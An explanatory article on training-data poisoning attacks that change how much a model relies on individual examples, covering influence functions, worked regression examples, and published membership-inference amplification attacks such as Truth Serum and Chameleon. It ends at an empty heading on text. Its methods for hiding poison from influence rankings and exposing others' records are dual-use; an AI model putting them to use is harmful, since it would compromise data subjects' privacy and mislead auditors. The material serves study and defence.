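# Training-data attacks that change what a model relies on, and whether they can be detected

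## What does it mean for a model to rely on a training example?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples to change the resulting machine-learning model. Most poisoning attacks target the model's outputs, for example by making a spam filter let one sender's mail through or an image classifier misread road signs that carry a certain sticker. A smaller family of attacks leaves ordinary predictions almost unchanged but changes how strongly the model depends, or appears to depend, on particular training examples. The literature has no settled name for this family; "sensitivity attack" is a working label. These attacks do harm where individual examples matter, such as in protecting the privacy of the person behind a record, paying a supplier of data, or deleting data on request.

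A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the training loss small. This loss measures the model's error and is a sum with one term for each training example. For a classifier, the term is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss and a confident wrong one adds a lot. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which their loss falls fastest, and moves the parameters a short step that way. Each example influences the parameters many times during training. How much the model relies on an example depends on where the parameters would have ended up without it.

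### Deleting an example and retraining

The most direct way to measure how much a model relies on a training example is to delete the example, train again from scratch and compare the two models. The difference is the leave-one-out effect, and its size is the model's reliance on, or sensitivity to, the example. One pair of training runs is rarely enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary by chance. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh et al., 2023) therefore compares the distributions of predictions from many models trained with the example and many trained without it. The paper's ground truth for some small fully connected networks took 4,500 training runs and 100 hours of GPU time.

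The comparison needs a query, which is an input on which both models make predictions. When the query is the deleted example itself, the effect is called self-influence, and researchers often use it to measure memorisation. One common version is the probability that a model trained with the example labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Suppose 98 of 100 models label a photograph correctly after training on it, and only 30 of 100 do so otherwise. The score is 0.68, which means the model's success on that photograph depends heavily on training on it. A photograph that resembles hundreds of others in the training set scores close to zero.

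### Influence functions

Statisticians worked out a cheaper substitute in the 1970s, for finding the observations that dominate a regression. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. In place of a deletion, they consider a very small change in the weight of one example in the training loss and compute how far the minimum of the loss shifts in response. An influence value is the resulting rate of change in some quantity of interest:

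IF(zᵢ, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here zᵢ is the training example, ℓᵢ is its loss, and φ is the quantity of interest, often called the observable. The observable can be anything computed from the parameters, but is usually the loss on a query.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's own loss, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. Its length reflects how badly the model fits the example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient into a displacement of the minimum. The minimum barely moves in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other training examples hold the parameters in place, an effect Koh and Liang call "resistance". It moves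 much further in nearly flat directions. If the curvature is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, the same gradient component produces a displacement a hundred times larger along the flatter axis. Multiplying by ∇φ then converts the displacement into a change in the observable. The minus sign is there because giving an example extra weight moves the parameters so as to lower its loss.

If φ is the loss on a query, an example with a negative influence value is helpful, because giving it more weight would lower that loss. Deleting an example reduces its weight from one to zero, so the leave-one-out effect is approximately the influence value with its sign flipped.

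Both the loss and the curvature matter in practice. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and recomputed influence with parts of the formula missing. Without the Hessian, every training image that shared the test image's label appeared helpful, although many were harmful. Leaving out the term that depends on training loss greatly overstated the influence of many images that had almost none.

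The derivation rests on three assumptions that are hard to satisfy for neural networks. The trained parameters must be at a minimum, where the gradient of the training loss is zero; the loss must have second derivatives; and the Hessian must be invertible, so that a slight reweighting of the data leads to exactly one new minimum nearby. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression trained on all ten handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest influence on a misclassified test digit, retrained without each in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The estimates are less dependable for deep networks, whose training usually stops before reaching a minimum and whose Hessians are typically not invertible.

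### Error times variance

The influence formula yields a number for each example but no immediate reason why one number is large and another small. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, supply the reason. In linear regression it takes an exact form. When example i leaves the training set, the prediction at that example changes by

vᵢ × eᵢ

where eᵢ is the prediction error (the original model's prediction minus the label) and vᵢ is the prediction variance, a measure of how loosely the remaining examples pin down the prediction at that input.

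A plain average, the simplest regression, shows how this works. Eleven people report a number, the model predicts their mean, and one report lies 10 above it. The error at that report is −10, and the variance, with ten other reports, is 1/10. Their product is −1, which is how far the mean moves when the report is removed. With 1,001 reports, the same mean and the same odd report, the prediction and the error are unchanged, but the variance is 1/1,000. Removing the odd report now moves the mean by only −0.01, so the model relies on it a hundred times less.

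Anyone who inspects the model's predictions on labelled data can see the error, but not the variance. In linear regression, the variance depends on the inputs of the other examples and on the regulariser (a penalty that keeps the parameters small), not on any labels. So reliance has a component that ordinary accuracy tests do not measure and that other people's data can alter.

In the exact formula, the variance vᵢ comes from the model trained without the example. A flexible model may fit a lone outlier so closely that almost no error remains. Judged by that error alone, the outlier would seem unimportant. But without the outlier, the model's prediction at that point would be very uncertain, so vᵢ is large and the product of the error and vᵢ can be substantial.

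The relation holds approximately for neural networks. Nickl and colleagues start from Bayesian updating, where removing an example means dividing its contribution out of the posterior distribution (the distribution over parameters that the data leave plausible). Many training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, approximate Bayesian updating, and for these, removing an example is like taking an ordinary training step on it in the opposite direction. Their memory-perturbation equation describes this step, and the influence function is a special case of it. With a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the change in the network's raw output fᵢ at example i is again roughly vᵢ × eᵢ, with vᵢ = ∇fᵢᵀ H⁻¹ ∇fᵢ. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ also appears here as the covariance of the posterior, so the directions in which the loss is flat are those in which the parameters have high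 variance.

When checked against actual retraining on three datasets, each with a different network, the estimates put examples in roughly the right order of sensitivity, though they were not exact. In all three, most examples had extremely low sensitivity and a small fraction accounted for most of the large values. Many of the highly sensitive images looked mislabelled or ambiguous, as the formula would predict, since a wrong label produces a large error and an unusual picture has few neighbours to constrain the model's prediction. In a small network trained on pictures of clothing, the sensitivity also concentrated on fewer and fewer examples as training went on. The average example is therefore a poor guide to a model's reliance on its data, because nearly all of that reliance is on a small fraction of examples.

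### Sampling the neighbourhood of a trained model

A large network's parameters can usually move in many directions without changing the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant γ to every curvature before inverting. The matrix is still far too big to handle directly, so it has to be approximated. EK-FAC, for example, breaks it into manageable blocks layer by layer, but such approximations introduce errors that more data will not remove.

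Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inversion altogether. They consider a cloud of models around the trained one, in which models with low training loss are more probable and a Gaussian penalty keeps the cloud from drifting away. The Bayesian influence function is a covariance over this cloud, with the sign reversed:

BIF(zᵢ, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

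If models in the cloud with a high loss on example i also tend to have a high loss on a query, the two losses depend on the same features of the parameters. Giving example i more weight would make models with a high ℓᵢ less probable, which would lower the expected loss on the query. This is why the formula has a minus sign. When the query is example i itself, the covariance becomes the variance of ℓᵢ over the cloud, which is the Bayesian form of self-influence.

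Kreer and colleagues sample from the cloud using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starting at the trained parameters. Each step combines a small move down the gradient of the training loss on a random batch, a pull back towards the starting point, and random noise. At each draw they record the loss on every training example and every query of interest, usually over several independent chains, and then compute the covariances from these losses. The method works on any differentiable model and doesn't require inverting a matrix. The model doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss, so the method also applies to a partly trained network.

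To leading order, the covariance of two losses equals ∇ℓᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ′, where β sets how strongly the training loss shapes the cloud and γ sets how tightly the penalty confines it (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*). Apart from the sign, this is the older influence function with damping. A flat direction gets a weight of 1/γ, which is large but finite. The covariance's higher-order terms also include effects of features of the loss that a quadratic approximation omits.

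To test their influence values, Kreer and colleagues retrained small image networks on many random subsets of the data and compared the resulting losses with the losses the values predicted. Their sampling method did about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, though the difference on larger datasets was within the margin of error. EK-FAC was roughly five times faster on these networks, which have about two million parameters, but the sampling method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models in their timing comparison. Retraining those language models was too expensive, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from the small networks. The choice of β and γ also remains partly a matter of judgement, and it is part of the definition of what is being measured.

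Kreer and colleagues often divide the covariance by the spread of each loss, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1 that is easier to compare across examples. But any loss correlates perfectly with itself, so normalised self-influence is 1 for every example and can't be used to measure how much the model relies on each one.

### Tracing gradients through training

A third family of methods looks back over the training run. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credits a training example with the drop in a query's loss that occurs each time training uses that example. In its ideal form the credits for all examples add up to the total drop between the start and end of training. For small steps, each credit is approximately the step size times the dot product of two gradients, one for the example and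 one for the query. If the gradients point the same way, a step that helps the example helps the query too. The practical version sums these products over a handful of saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′)

where wₖ is the saved parameter vector at checkpoint k and ηₖ the step size. A positive score marks a helpful example, the reverse of the convention above. There is no Hessian to invert, but the accuracy depends on which checkpoints one keeps, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. Late checkpoints tend to be less informative because the loss has flattened and the gradients are small.

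Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and ranking all the training images by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. When they used influence functions or another existing method, the top fifth contained fewer than half of them.

TracIn and leave-one-out retraining can disagree because TracIn measures how much an example reduced the loss during training, while leave-one-out retraining measures how deleting it changes the model. If a training set holds two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing, so the leave-one-out effect is close to zero even when the pair matters a great deal. TracIn gives credit to both copies. A person who wants a record removed, or wants payment for supplying it, might care about either measure.

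### Reading reliance from outside

All these methods need access to the model's parameters, its training run or its data. Someone who can only query the finished model can use membership inference, a less direct method that uses the model's outputs to decide whether a given example was in its training set. Membership inference works to the extent that the example's presence changed those outputs, so its success is a sign of reliance. *Why Train More?* (2023) observes that the two are so closely linked that a single leave-one-out procedure yields both the outcome of a membership attack and an estimate of memorisation.

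The crudest membership inference attack guesses that any example with a low loss was in the training set. This produces false positives, because some examples are easy even for models that weren't trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this with a likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many "shadow" models (256 in most of the paper's experiments) on random samples of similar data, so that each target example appears in half of the training sets. The attacker then measures each shadow model's confidence in the example's label, and fits one bell curve to the results from models trained on the example and another to the results from the rest. Finally, the attacker queries the real model and checks which curve better explains its confidence. The gap between the curves is in effect the example's self-influence,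 averaged over many possible training sets.

Average accuracy can hide how well such an attack identifies individual members, just as average sensitivity hides the few examples on which a model depends heavily. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the crude low-loss attack was right about 60% of the time over equal numbers of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. One sets the threshold so that the attack mislabels only, say, one non-member in a thousand, and then counts the share of members it identifies. At that setting, the low-loss attack identified 0.0% of the members of the CIFAR-10 training set, and LiRA identified 8.4%. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA would correctly identify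 about 2,100 members and mislabel 25 non-members.

LiRA was long impractical for large language models because each shadow model must be trained separately. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports the first strong attacks at that scale and finds that LiRA clearly beats guessing on pre-trained models.

Failing to detect that an example was in the training set is weaker evidence about the model's reliance on it than succeeding. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) argues that an attack needs an example's influence to be unique, not just strong. If other records could have had the same influence, the attacker cannot tell which of them was in the training set, however strong that influence is.

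### Sensitivity to data and sensitivity to inputs

In machine learning, "sensitivity" also commonly means how much a trained model's output changes when someone slightly alters the input but leaves the parameters fixed. Adversarial examples, such as images with faint noise that flips a classifier's answer, exploit this sensitivity to input. Reliance on training data concerns how the output for the same input changes when a different training set changes the parameters.

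A model's sensitivity to its input doesn't imply sensitivity to any one training example, or the reverse. If a model always predicts the average of three training reports, changing the input has no effect on the prediction, but removing one report may change it a good deal. If a model is a steep straight line fitted through a million points, a small change in the input changes the prediction sharply, but removing any one point hardly changes it.

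## How can reliance change while predictions stay the same?

Reliance is roughly error times variance, so new data that change the variance but not the fit will change the reliance without changing the predictions. A least-squares example with one parameter is enough to prove that this can happen, and it can be worked out by hand.

### A fourth point on the line

The model predicts y = βx, a straight line through the origin. Training picks the slope β that minimises half the sum of squared errors, which gives

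β = Σxy / Σx²

A least-squares line through the origin is fitted to three training points, (1,3), (2,3) and (1,3). The sum of xy is 12 and the sum of x² is 6, so the slope is 2. Without (2,3), the sums are 6 and 2, and the slope is 3. Including (2,3) therefore lowers the slope by 1, and this change measures the model's reliance on that point.

Adding (3,6), which lies exactly on the fitted line, changes the sums to 30 and 15 but leaves the slope at 2, so the model's predictions stay the same at every input. Removing (2,3) now leaves sums of 24 and 11, which give a slope of 24/11, or about 2.18. The removal therefore shifts the slope by about 0.18 instead of 1, a 5.5-fold drop in the model's reliance on (2,3).

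An exact formula from Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, shows where the drop comes from. When a set S of points leaves the data, the slope moves by

β₋S − β = (Σ x·e over the points in S) / (Σ x² over the points that remain)

where e is the prediction error. The numerator adds up the gradients of the departing points, which are their pull on the slope. The denominator is the curvature of the loss that the remaining points supply. The pull of (2,3) is 2 × 1 = 2 in both data sets, but the curvature left behind is 2 in one and 11 in the other. A point further out on the same line does more. With (10,20) in place of (3,6), the remaining curvature is 102 and the shift is about 0.02.

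For a regression model, an attacker can easily make points that add curvature without any pull, by querying the model at any input and using its output as the label. This is harder for a classifier with hard labels. In logistic regression, where the model gives label 1 a probability p, an example's pull is (p − y)x and its curvature is p(1 − p)x². An example that the model already classifies with near certainty has almost no pull, but it also adds almost no curvature. The attacker can instead use several copies of one input, labelled in the proportions that the model predicts. Where p is 0.8, the pulls of four copies labelled 1 and one labelled 0 cancel exactly, and together the copies add five times 0.16x² to the curvature. The drawback for the attacker is that the batch contains contradictory labels for the same input.

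### Raising reliance instead of lowering it

The example also works in reverse. Suppose the training set already contains a data supplier's own point, (3,6), and the supplier replaces it with (0,0). The new point adds nothing to either sum, so the slope stays at 2, but reliance on (2,3) rises from 0.18 to 1. The supplier did not change (2,3), and the person behind that record would see no difference in the model's predictions.

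The supplier had to remove data to do this, because adding points cannot raise an existing point's leverage. Leverage is how much the model's prediction at a point moves when that point's label moves by one unit. In this model it is x²/Σx², so the leverage of (2,3) is 4/6 without (3,6) and 4/15 with it. Leverages always sum to the number of independent directions in the inputs, which here is one, so a new point takes its share from a fixed total. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (Cohen, Lee et al., 2014) proves a stronger result, that reducing the weight of one row of data never lowers the leverage of any other row. It follows that adding a row never raises another row's leverage. *Input Sparsity Time Low-Rank Approximation via Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2015) extends the result to a regularised form of leverage.

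Removing point i changes the prediction at that point by its error times h/(1 − h), where h is its leverage. Added points never raise h, and if they leave the fit unchanged, the error stays the same too, so they can reduce this effect but not increase it. They can, however, increase a point's effect on other predictions. For example, in a two-parameter model where every training input is either (1,0) or (0,1), removing an example of one type doesn't affect predictions for the other. After a new point is added at (1,1), exactly on the fit, the same removal does affect them.

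Even the narrow version does not apply to neural networks. In linear regression, each point adds x² to the curvature whatever its label, and x² is never negative. For a network, the second derivative of the loss on one example has an extra term, the error multiplied by the second derivative of the network's output. This term can have either sign, so an added example can reduce the curvature. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) notes that a network's Hessian is in general not positive semidefinite, so the loss can curve downwards in some directions.

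A model with one parameter w can show this, provided its predictions aren't all linear in w. Let it predict w at x = 1 and w² at x = 2, and train it on ten points at x = 1 whose labels average 1. Training gives w = 1. If one of the ten points has the label 2, removing it moves w to 8/9, a shift of 0.11. Now add the points (2,5) and (1,−7) to the original ten. Their loss gradients at w = 1 are −8 and +8, which cancel, and w = 1 is still the only minimum of the total loss, so both predictions stay at 1. But the two additions lower the curvature of the loss at w = 1 from 10 to 7, and removing the point labelled 2 now moves w to 0.79, a shift of 0.21. Adding points, without changing any existing ones, has nearly doubled the model's reliance on that point. These additions would be easy to detect from the training losses, because the model misses one label by 4 and the other by 8.

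Reliance may also change in a large network because many parameter settings give nearly the same predictions on ordinary inputs, and added data may move training from one such setting to another. The variance that Nickl and colleagues use in their approximation for networks depends on gradients and a Hessian computed at the trained parameters, so it can change when those parameters do. A rise in reliance is therefore possible in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how large a rise an attacker can produce in a real network.

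### Points that cancel

The points (2,9) and (2,−1) lie five units above and five units below the line. Adding both to the original three points gives sums of 28 and 14, so the slope is again 2. Removing only (2,9) lowers the slope to 1, and removing only (2,−1) raises it to 3. Removing both returns it to 2. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) calls it "cancellation" when deleting a set of points has less effect than deleting part of it.

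The pair also adds 8 to the curvature, so it cuts reliance on (2,3) from 1 to 0.2, about as much as (3,6) did. But the two points would stand out at the top of a ranking by influence, because each has five times the error of (2,3) at the same input and therefore five times the influence value. A check that totalled influence over the supplier's whole batch would correctly return zero, because deleting the whole batch changes no prediction.

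### Why a ranking by influence misses the added point

The point (3,6) is much harder to find. Its error is zero, so the gradient of its loss is zero, and the influence formula gives zero for every prediction and every other observable. Retraining without (3,6) still gives a slope of 2, so the approximation is correct here. Any ranking of the training set by influence puts this point last, alongside all the ordinary examples that the model already fits.

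What (3,6) changes is the influence of other points. To see how, give an added point k the weight ε and write x_k for its input, a column of numbers if the model has several parameters. The point lies on the fit, so the trained parameters stay put, and so do the gradients of all the other examples. Only the Hessian changes, from H to H + ε x_k x_kᵀ. The product H⁻¹H is the identity matrix whatever ε is, so its derivative is zero:

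(dH⁻¹/dε) H + H⁻¹ x_k x_kᵀ = 0

Multiplying on the right by H⁻¹ and rearranging gives the change in the inverse per unit of weight, starting from ε = 0:

dH⁻¹/dε = −H⁻¹ x_k x_kᵀ H⁻¹

Put this into the influence formula for another example i and an observable φ, and the two minus signs cancel:

d IF(zᵢ, φ)/dε = (∇φᵀ H⁻¹ x_k) (x_kᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ)

The right-hand side is a product of two overlaps, both weighted by the inverse Hessian. One is between the added input and the direction that matters to the observable, and the other is between the added input and the pull of example i. The added point increases the curvature of the loss along its own input direction, so example i can move the model less along that direction. If either overlap is zero, the effect is zero. The effect is second-order because it is a change in a derivative. Changing the weight of k alone does not change the observable, and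 the effect appears only when the weight of i changes too.

For the three-point data set, with the slope itself as the observable, the overlaps are 3/6 and (3 × 2)/6, so the influence of (2,3) rises from −1/3 at a rate of 0.5 per unit of weight. Extrapolating to a full unit of weight would overshoot to +1/6, because adding 9 to a curvature of 6 is a large change. The exact update, the Sherman–Morrison formula, divides the 0.5 by 1 + x_kᵀH⁻¹x_k, which is 2.5 here, so the influence ends at −1/3 + 0.2, or −2/15.

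So the influence value of (2,3) shrinks 2.5-fold while the true reliance shrinks 5.5-fold. Hu and colleagues point out that the influence function leaves out leverage even in linear regression, where many researchers had thought it was accurate. The actual effect of removing a point is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage.

| Training data | Slope | Slope without (2,3) | Actual shift | Shift estimated from the influence value |
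|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3), (2,3), (1,3) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| the same, with (3,6) | 2 | 2.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| the same, with (2,9) and (2,−1) | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Anyone comparing influence values before and after the attack would see which way reliance on (2,3) changed, but would badly underestimate how much.

The estimate can fail altogether at very high leverage. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, generated 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The fitted slope was nearly 1 with the outlier and nearly −1 without it, yet a ranking by influence value picked one of the original 1,000 points as the most influential. The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its error is almost zero, which makes its influence value almost zero too. Unlike (3,6), which has no leave-one-out effect,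 the outlier has a very large one that its influence value fails to capture.

Methods that don't use the influence formula treat (3,6) slightly differently. TracIn, which adds up gradient products over the training run, would give it a fairly high score if the saved checkpoints include early ones, when the slope was still far from 2. The example would then look useful rather than suspicious. The Bayesian influence function gives (3,6) no influence on predictions, but the covariance between its loss and another example's loss is not quite zero, because both losses contain a squared term in the distance from the trained slope.

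### Looking at pairs

Removing (2,3) raises the slope to 2.18. The line then no longer passes through (3,6), so that point now holds the slope down. Removing (3,6) as well raises the slope by another 0.82, to 3. Together the two removals raise the slope by 1, although removing only (2,3) raises it by 0.18 and removing only (3,6) doesn't change it. Konrad and Kuschnig describe influence as "masked" when it appears only after other observations have been removed.

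Their paper also gives a fast way to find the set of a given size whose removal changes a single regression coefficient most. The algorithm scores each point by its pull plus a multiple of its curvature, then adjusts the multiple and repeats until the chosen set stops changing. A point with no pull can therefore still be chosen, and among the four points here, removing (2,3) and (3,6) raises the slope more than removing any other pair. Choosing 100,000 points out of a million took less than a fifth of a second.

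Finding such a set proves little about tampering, however. Konrad and Kuschnig re-examined seven randomised trials of small loans to poor households, whose data nobody had poisoned. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven.

*Influence Analysis with Panel Data* (2023) offers a more direct diagnostic for linear models of units observed repeatedly over time, a plot of how much each unit changes another unit's influence. This comes close to measuring the quantity that (3,6) alters. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of training examples, so 50,000 training images make about 2.5 billion ordered pairs for each query.

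The tools are weaker for neural networks. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a pairwise term to the usual sum of influence values. The corrected score tracked retraining better than the plain sum in six combinations of data set and model. But the pairwise term multiplies the parameter shifts that the two examples each cause on their own. The shift for (3,6) is zero, so the corrected score would be zero as well.

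An older correction, in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, works on the retrained parameters instead, so it includes the change in curvature. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, it still underestimated the true effects of removing groups and correlated with them only marginally better than the first-order estimate. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because, when the loss is not convex, the retrained parameters need not vary smoothly with an example's weight, which makes a second-order expansion in that weight unstable. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) simplifies further by assuming, in its derivation of the second-order effect, that third derivatives of the loss are negligible. In a network, those derivatives describe how the curvature changes as the parameters move, and that change is one of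 the ways an attack could work.

### Three things a changed score can mean

A reported change in how much a model depends on an example may be any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

The reliance may really have changed, as it did when (3,6) joined the data. Confirming this requires retraining with and without the target example, on both the original and the altered data, and comparing the shift that removing the example causes in each case. For a network, each of these four setups needs many training runs.

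An attack can also change the measured score without changing the model's reliance on an example. Suppose the slope in the least-squares model is stored as a product of two parameters, β = ab. The settings a = 1, b = 2 and a = 10, b = 0.2 give the same line, and retraining without (2,3) gives a slope of 3 in either case. But the product of two examples' gradients, which TracIn sums, is proportional to a² + b², which is about 5 for the first setting and 100 for the second. The score is therefore about twenty times higher for the second setting, although the reliance is the same. This is a successful attack if a payment depends on the score, but it has no effect on whether the model has memorised a record.

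The damage may instead appear only after a later disturbance, as with (2,9) and (2,−1). The line is correct while both points stay in the data, but its slope falls to 1 if someone has (2,9) deleted. Attacks that use deletion requests work on this principle. Retraining without (2,3) would not reveal the problem. The only direct test is to carry out the disturbance, whether a deletion or a small change to an input, and compare its effect with the effect on a model trained on clean data.

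## Can an attacker make a model memorise someone else's data?

In linear regression, adding points that leave the fit unchanged cannot make the prediction at an existing point depend more on that point. An attacker can get around this limit by letting one prediction change. If new data increase the model's error on one record but on little else, it starts to matter whether that record is in the training set.

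Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build a privacy attack in *Truth Serum*. Their attacker adds data to the training set once, before training begins, and afterwards can only query the finished model. The attacker wants to learn something about another person's record, such as whether it was in the training set.

### Turning a record into an outlier

The attacker needs a model that behaves differently depending on whether the owner's record was in the training data. Adding many copies of that record wouldn't help, because the model would then memorise it even if the owner had never contributed it.

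The attack works perfectly against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by majority vote among the k closest training examples. With k = 3, the attacker adds two copies of the target record, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a third example very close by with the same wrong label. If the owner's original record is in the data, the three closest examples to the target are that record and the two copies, so the classifier predicts the right label by two votes to one. If the original is absent, the nearby example takes its place and the classifier predicts the wrong label. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty whether the record was in the data, even if it sits deep inside a cluster of similar records and removing it before the attack would have changed no prediction.

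Neural networks don't classify by vote, so an attacker can't force a tie in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the fact that outliers are the easiest records to attack, because a model has a much lower loss on an outlier it trained on than on one it didn't. They could not alter the target image, so they made it an outlier by adding copies that all had the same wrong label, while the original kept its correct one.

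A simple average shows how this changes the model's reliance on the target. Suppose the model's probability that a picture shows a ship is the share of "ship" labels among the training pictures that resemble it. If there are ten such pictures, all labelled "ship", adding the target, another ship, leaves the probability at 1. The attacker then adds ten copies of the target labelled "frog". The probability is now 10/20 without the target and 11/21 with it, so adding the target now raises it by 0.024. The copies halve the variance, from 1/10 to 1/20, but they raise the error from zero to almost a half.

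A large network can react more strongly than an average would, because it can treat one picture differently from its neighbours. But it cannot fit contradictory labels on the same picture. With one correctly labelled original and 16 mislabelled copies, the best possible fit gives the true label a probability of 1/17, or about 6%, compared with zero if the original is absent.

### Results on images

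To test the attack on CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 target images at random and trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the original images plus the poisons, so about half of the networks trained on any given target. They then ran LiRA, the membership test that compares confidences from models trained with and without an example. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, eight poisons per target raised LiRA's true-positive rate from 7% to 59%, and a single poison raised it 1.75-fold. To identify half of the members, an attacker would have mistaken 24% of non-members for members without poisoning, and 0.05% with it. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the true-positive rate rose from 22% to 69%.

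The attack did the most damage to the images that had been safest. For the 5% of images least vulnerable to LiRA, adding four poisoned examples per target raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. The rate hardly changed for the most vulnerable 5%, where LiRA already found 73% of members. Having a very typical record therefore doesn't protect a person, since an attacker can make it atypical by adding a few examples.

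The wrong label has to be the same on every copy. When the researchers gave four copies four different wrong labels, LiRA did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poisoning, because the network spread its probability over many classes and the original barely shifted those probabilities. The attacker does not need an exact copy of the target. When the attacker had only a similar picture, such as the same object from another angle, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

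Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. Normally each image needs its own threshold, which the attacker estimates by training shadow models. The poisons push the model's confidences on different images onto roughly the same scale, so one threshold works for all of them. With 16 poisons per target and no shadow models, the attack found 43% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.1% without poisoning, which is no better than guessing.

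Running 250 attacks at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled images added to about 25,000 genuine ones, lowered test accuracy from 92% to 88%. An attack on one image adds only eight or sixteen pictures and should reduce accuracy far less. LiRA's success on untargeted images stayed the same.

But the prediction on the target changes drastically. For one picture of a ship, the networks' confidence in the right label was above 99.9% before the attack, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 poisons, it fell to between 0.4% and 28.5% for networks that had trained on the picture and to between 0% and 2.4% for those that hadn't. Anyone who ran the finished model on that picture would see that something was wrong. *Truth Serum* is therefore a sensitivity attack in a looser sense than the least-squares example, where the point (3,6) changed no predictions, because it preserves ordinary predictions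 but changes the one on the target.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried an attack on all of another party's data at once, for cases such as two hospitals that pool their records. The attacker supplied half of the training set and gave all of its images the same label. The true-positive rate over the other party's images rose from 9% to 16%.

### Correct labels, and models that reveal only labels

Mislabelled duplicates are easy to spot, and Tramèr and colleagues made no attempt to hide them. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) develops a version with correct labels. It applies when the victim takes a public feature extractor (the front part of a trained network, which turns a picture into a list of features) and trains only a small classifier on top. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures from other classes, so that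 the extractor gives them features typical of the target class. If the target class is aeroplanes, a changed picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person and is still labelled "dog", but the classifier receives the features of an aeroplane. To fit such examples, the classifier has to draw a more intricate boundary around the genuine aeroplanes, which makes it more likely to overfit to them.

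Their attack raises exposure for a whole class and uses far more poison, with 1,000 poisoned pictures to 10,000 clean ones. With VGG16, one of five extractors they tried on CIFAR-10, correctly labelled poison raised the chance that a random member of the class scored above a random non-member from 62% to 87%. Openly mislabelled poison raised it to 90%. Test accuracy fell by three to four points either way. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of members identified rose only from 1.1% to 2.7% with correct labels and 4.6% with wrong ones, though the researchers used a weaker membership test than LiRA for these figures.

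The correctly labelled version also depends on the victim not training the extractor further. When Chen and colleagues let training adjust it, the disguised pictures drifted back to the features of their own classes and poisoning no longer had an effect, with 62% both with and without it. The mislabelled pictures still reached 90%.

Many deployed models return only a label, such as "loan refused", with no confidence score. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that the *Truth Serum* poisons backfire on these models, cutting the true-positive rate of an existing label-only membership test to 0% at a 1% false-positive rate. The poisons include so many mislabelled copies of the target that the model mislabels it whether or not it trained on the original.

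The vote example shows why confidences still leak when labels do not. With a hundred "frog" copies, the probability of "ship" is 10/110 without the target and 11/111 with it. The target raises the odds on "ship" by a tenth, just as it did with ten copies. With ten copies, that was enough to break a tie, but with a hundred, "frog" wins by a wide margin with or without the target, so the label stays the same. A model's reliance on an example may be large when measured on one output and zero when measured on another.

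So the number of poisons has to suit the target. Chaudhari and colleagues add poisoned copies of the target one at a time and stop once models trained without the target usually misclassify it, while many models trained with it still classify it correctly. On CIFAR-10 this took 1.4 copies per target on average. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack had a true-positive rate of 22.8%, compared with 8.1% for the best fixed number of copies and 1.3% for the best earlier label-only attack. Attacking 500 targets at once lowered test accuracy by less than two percentage points.

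### Secrets in text

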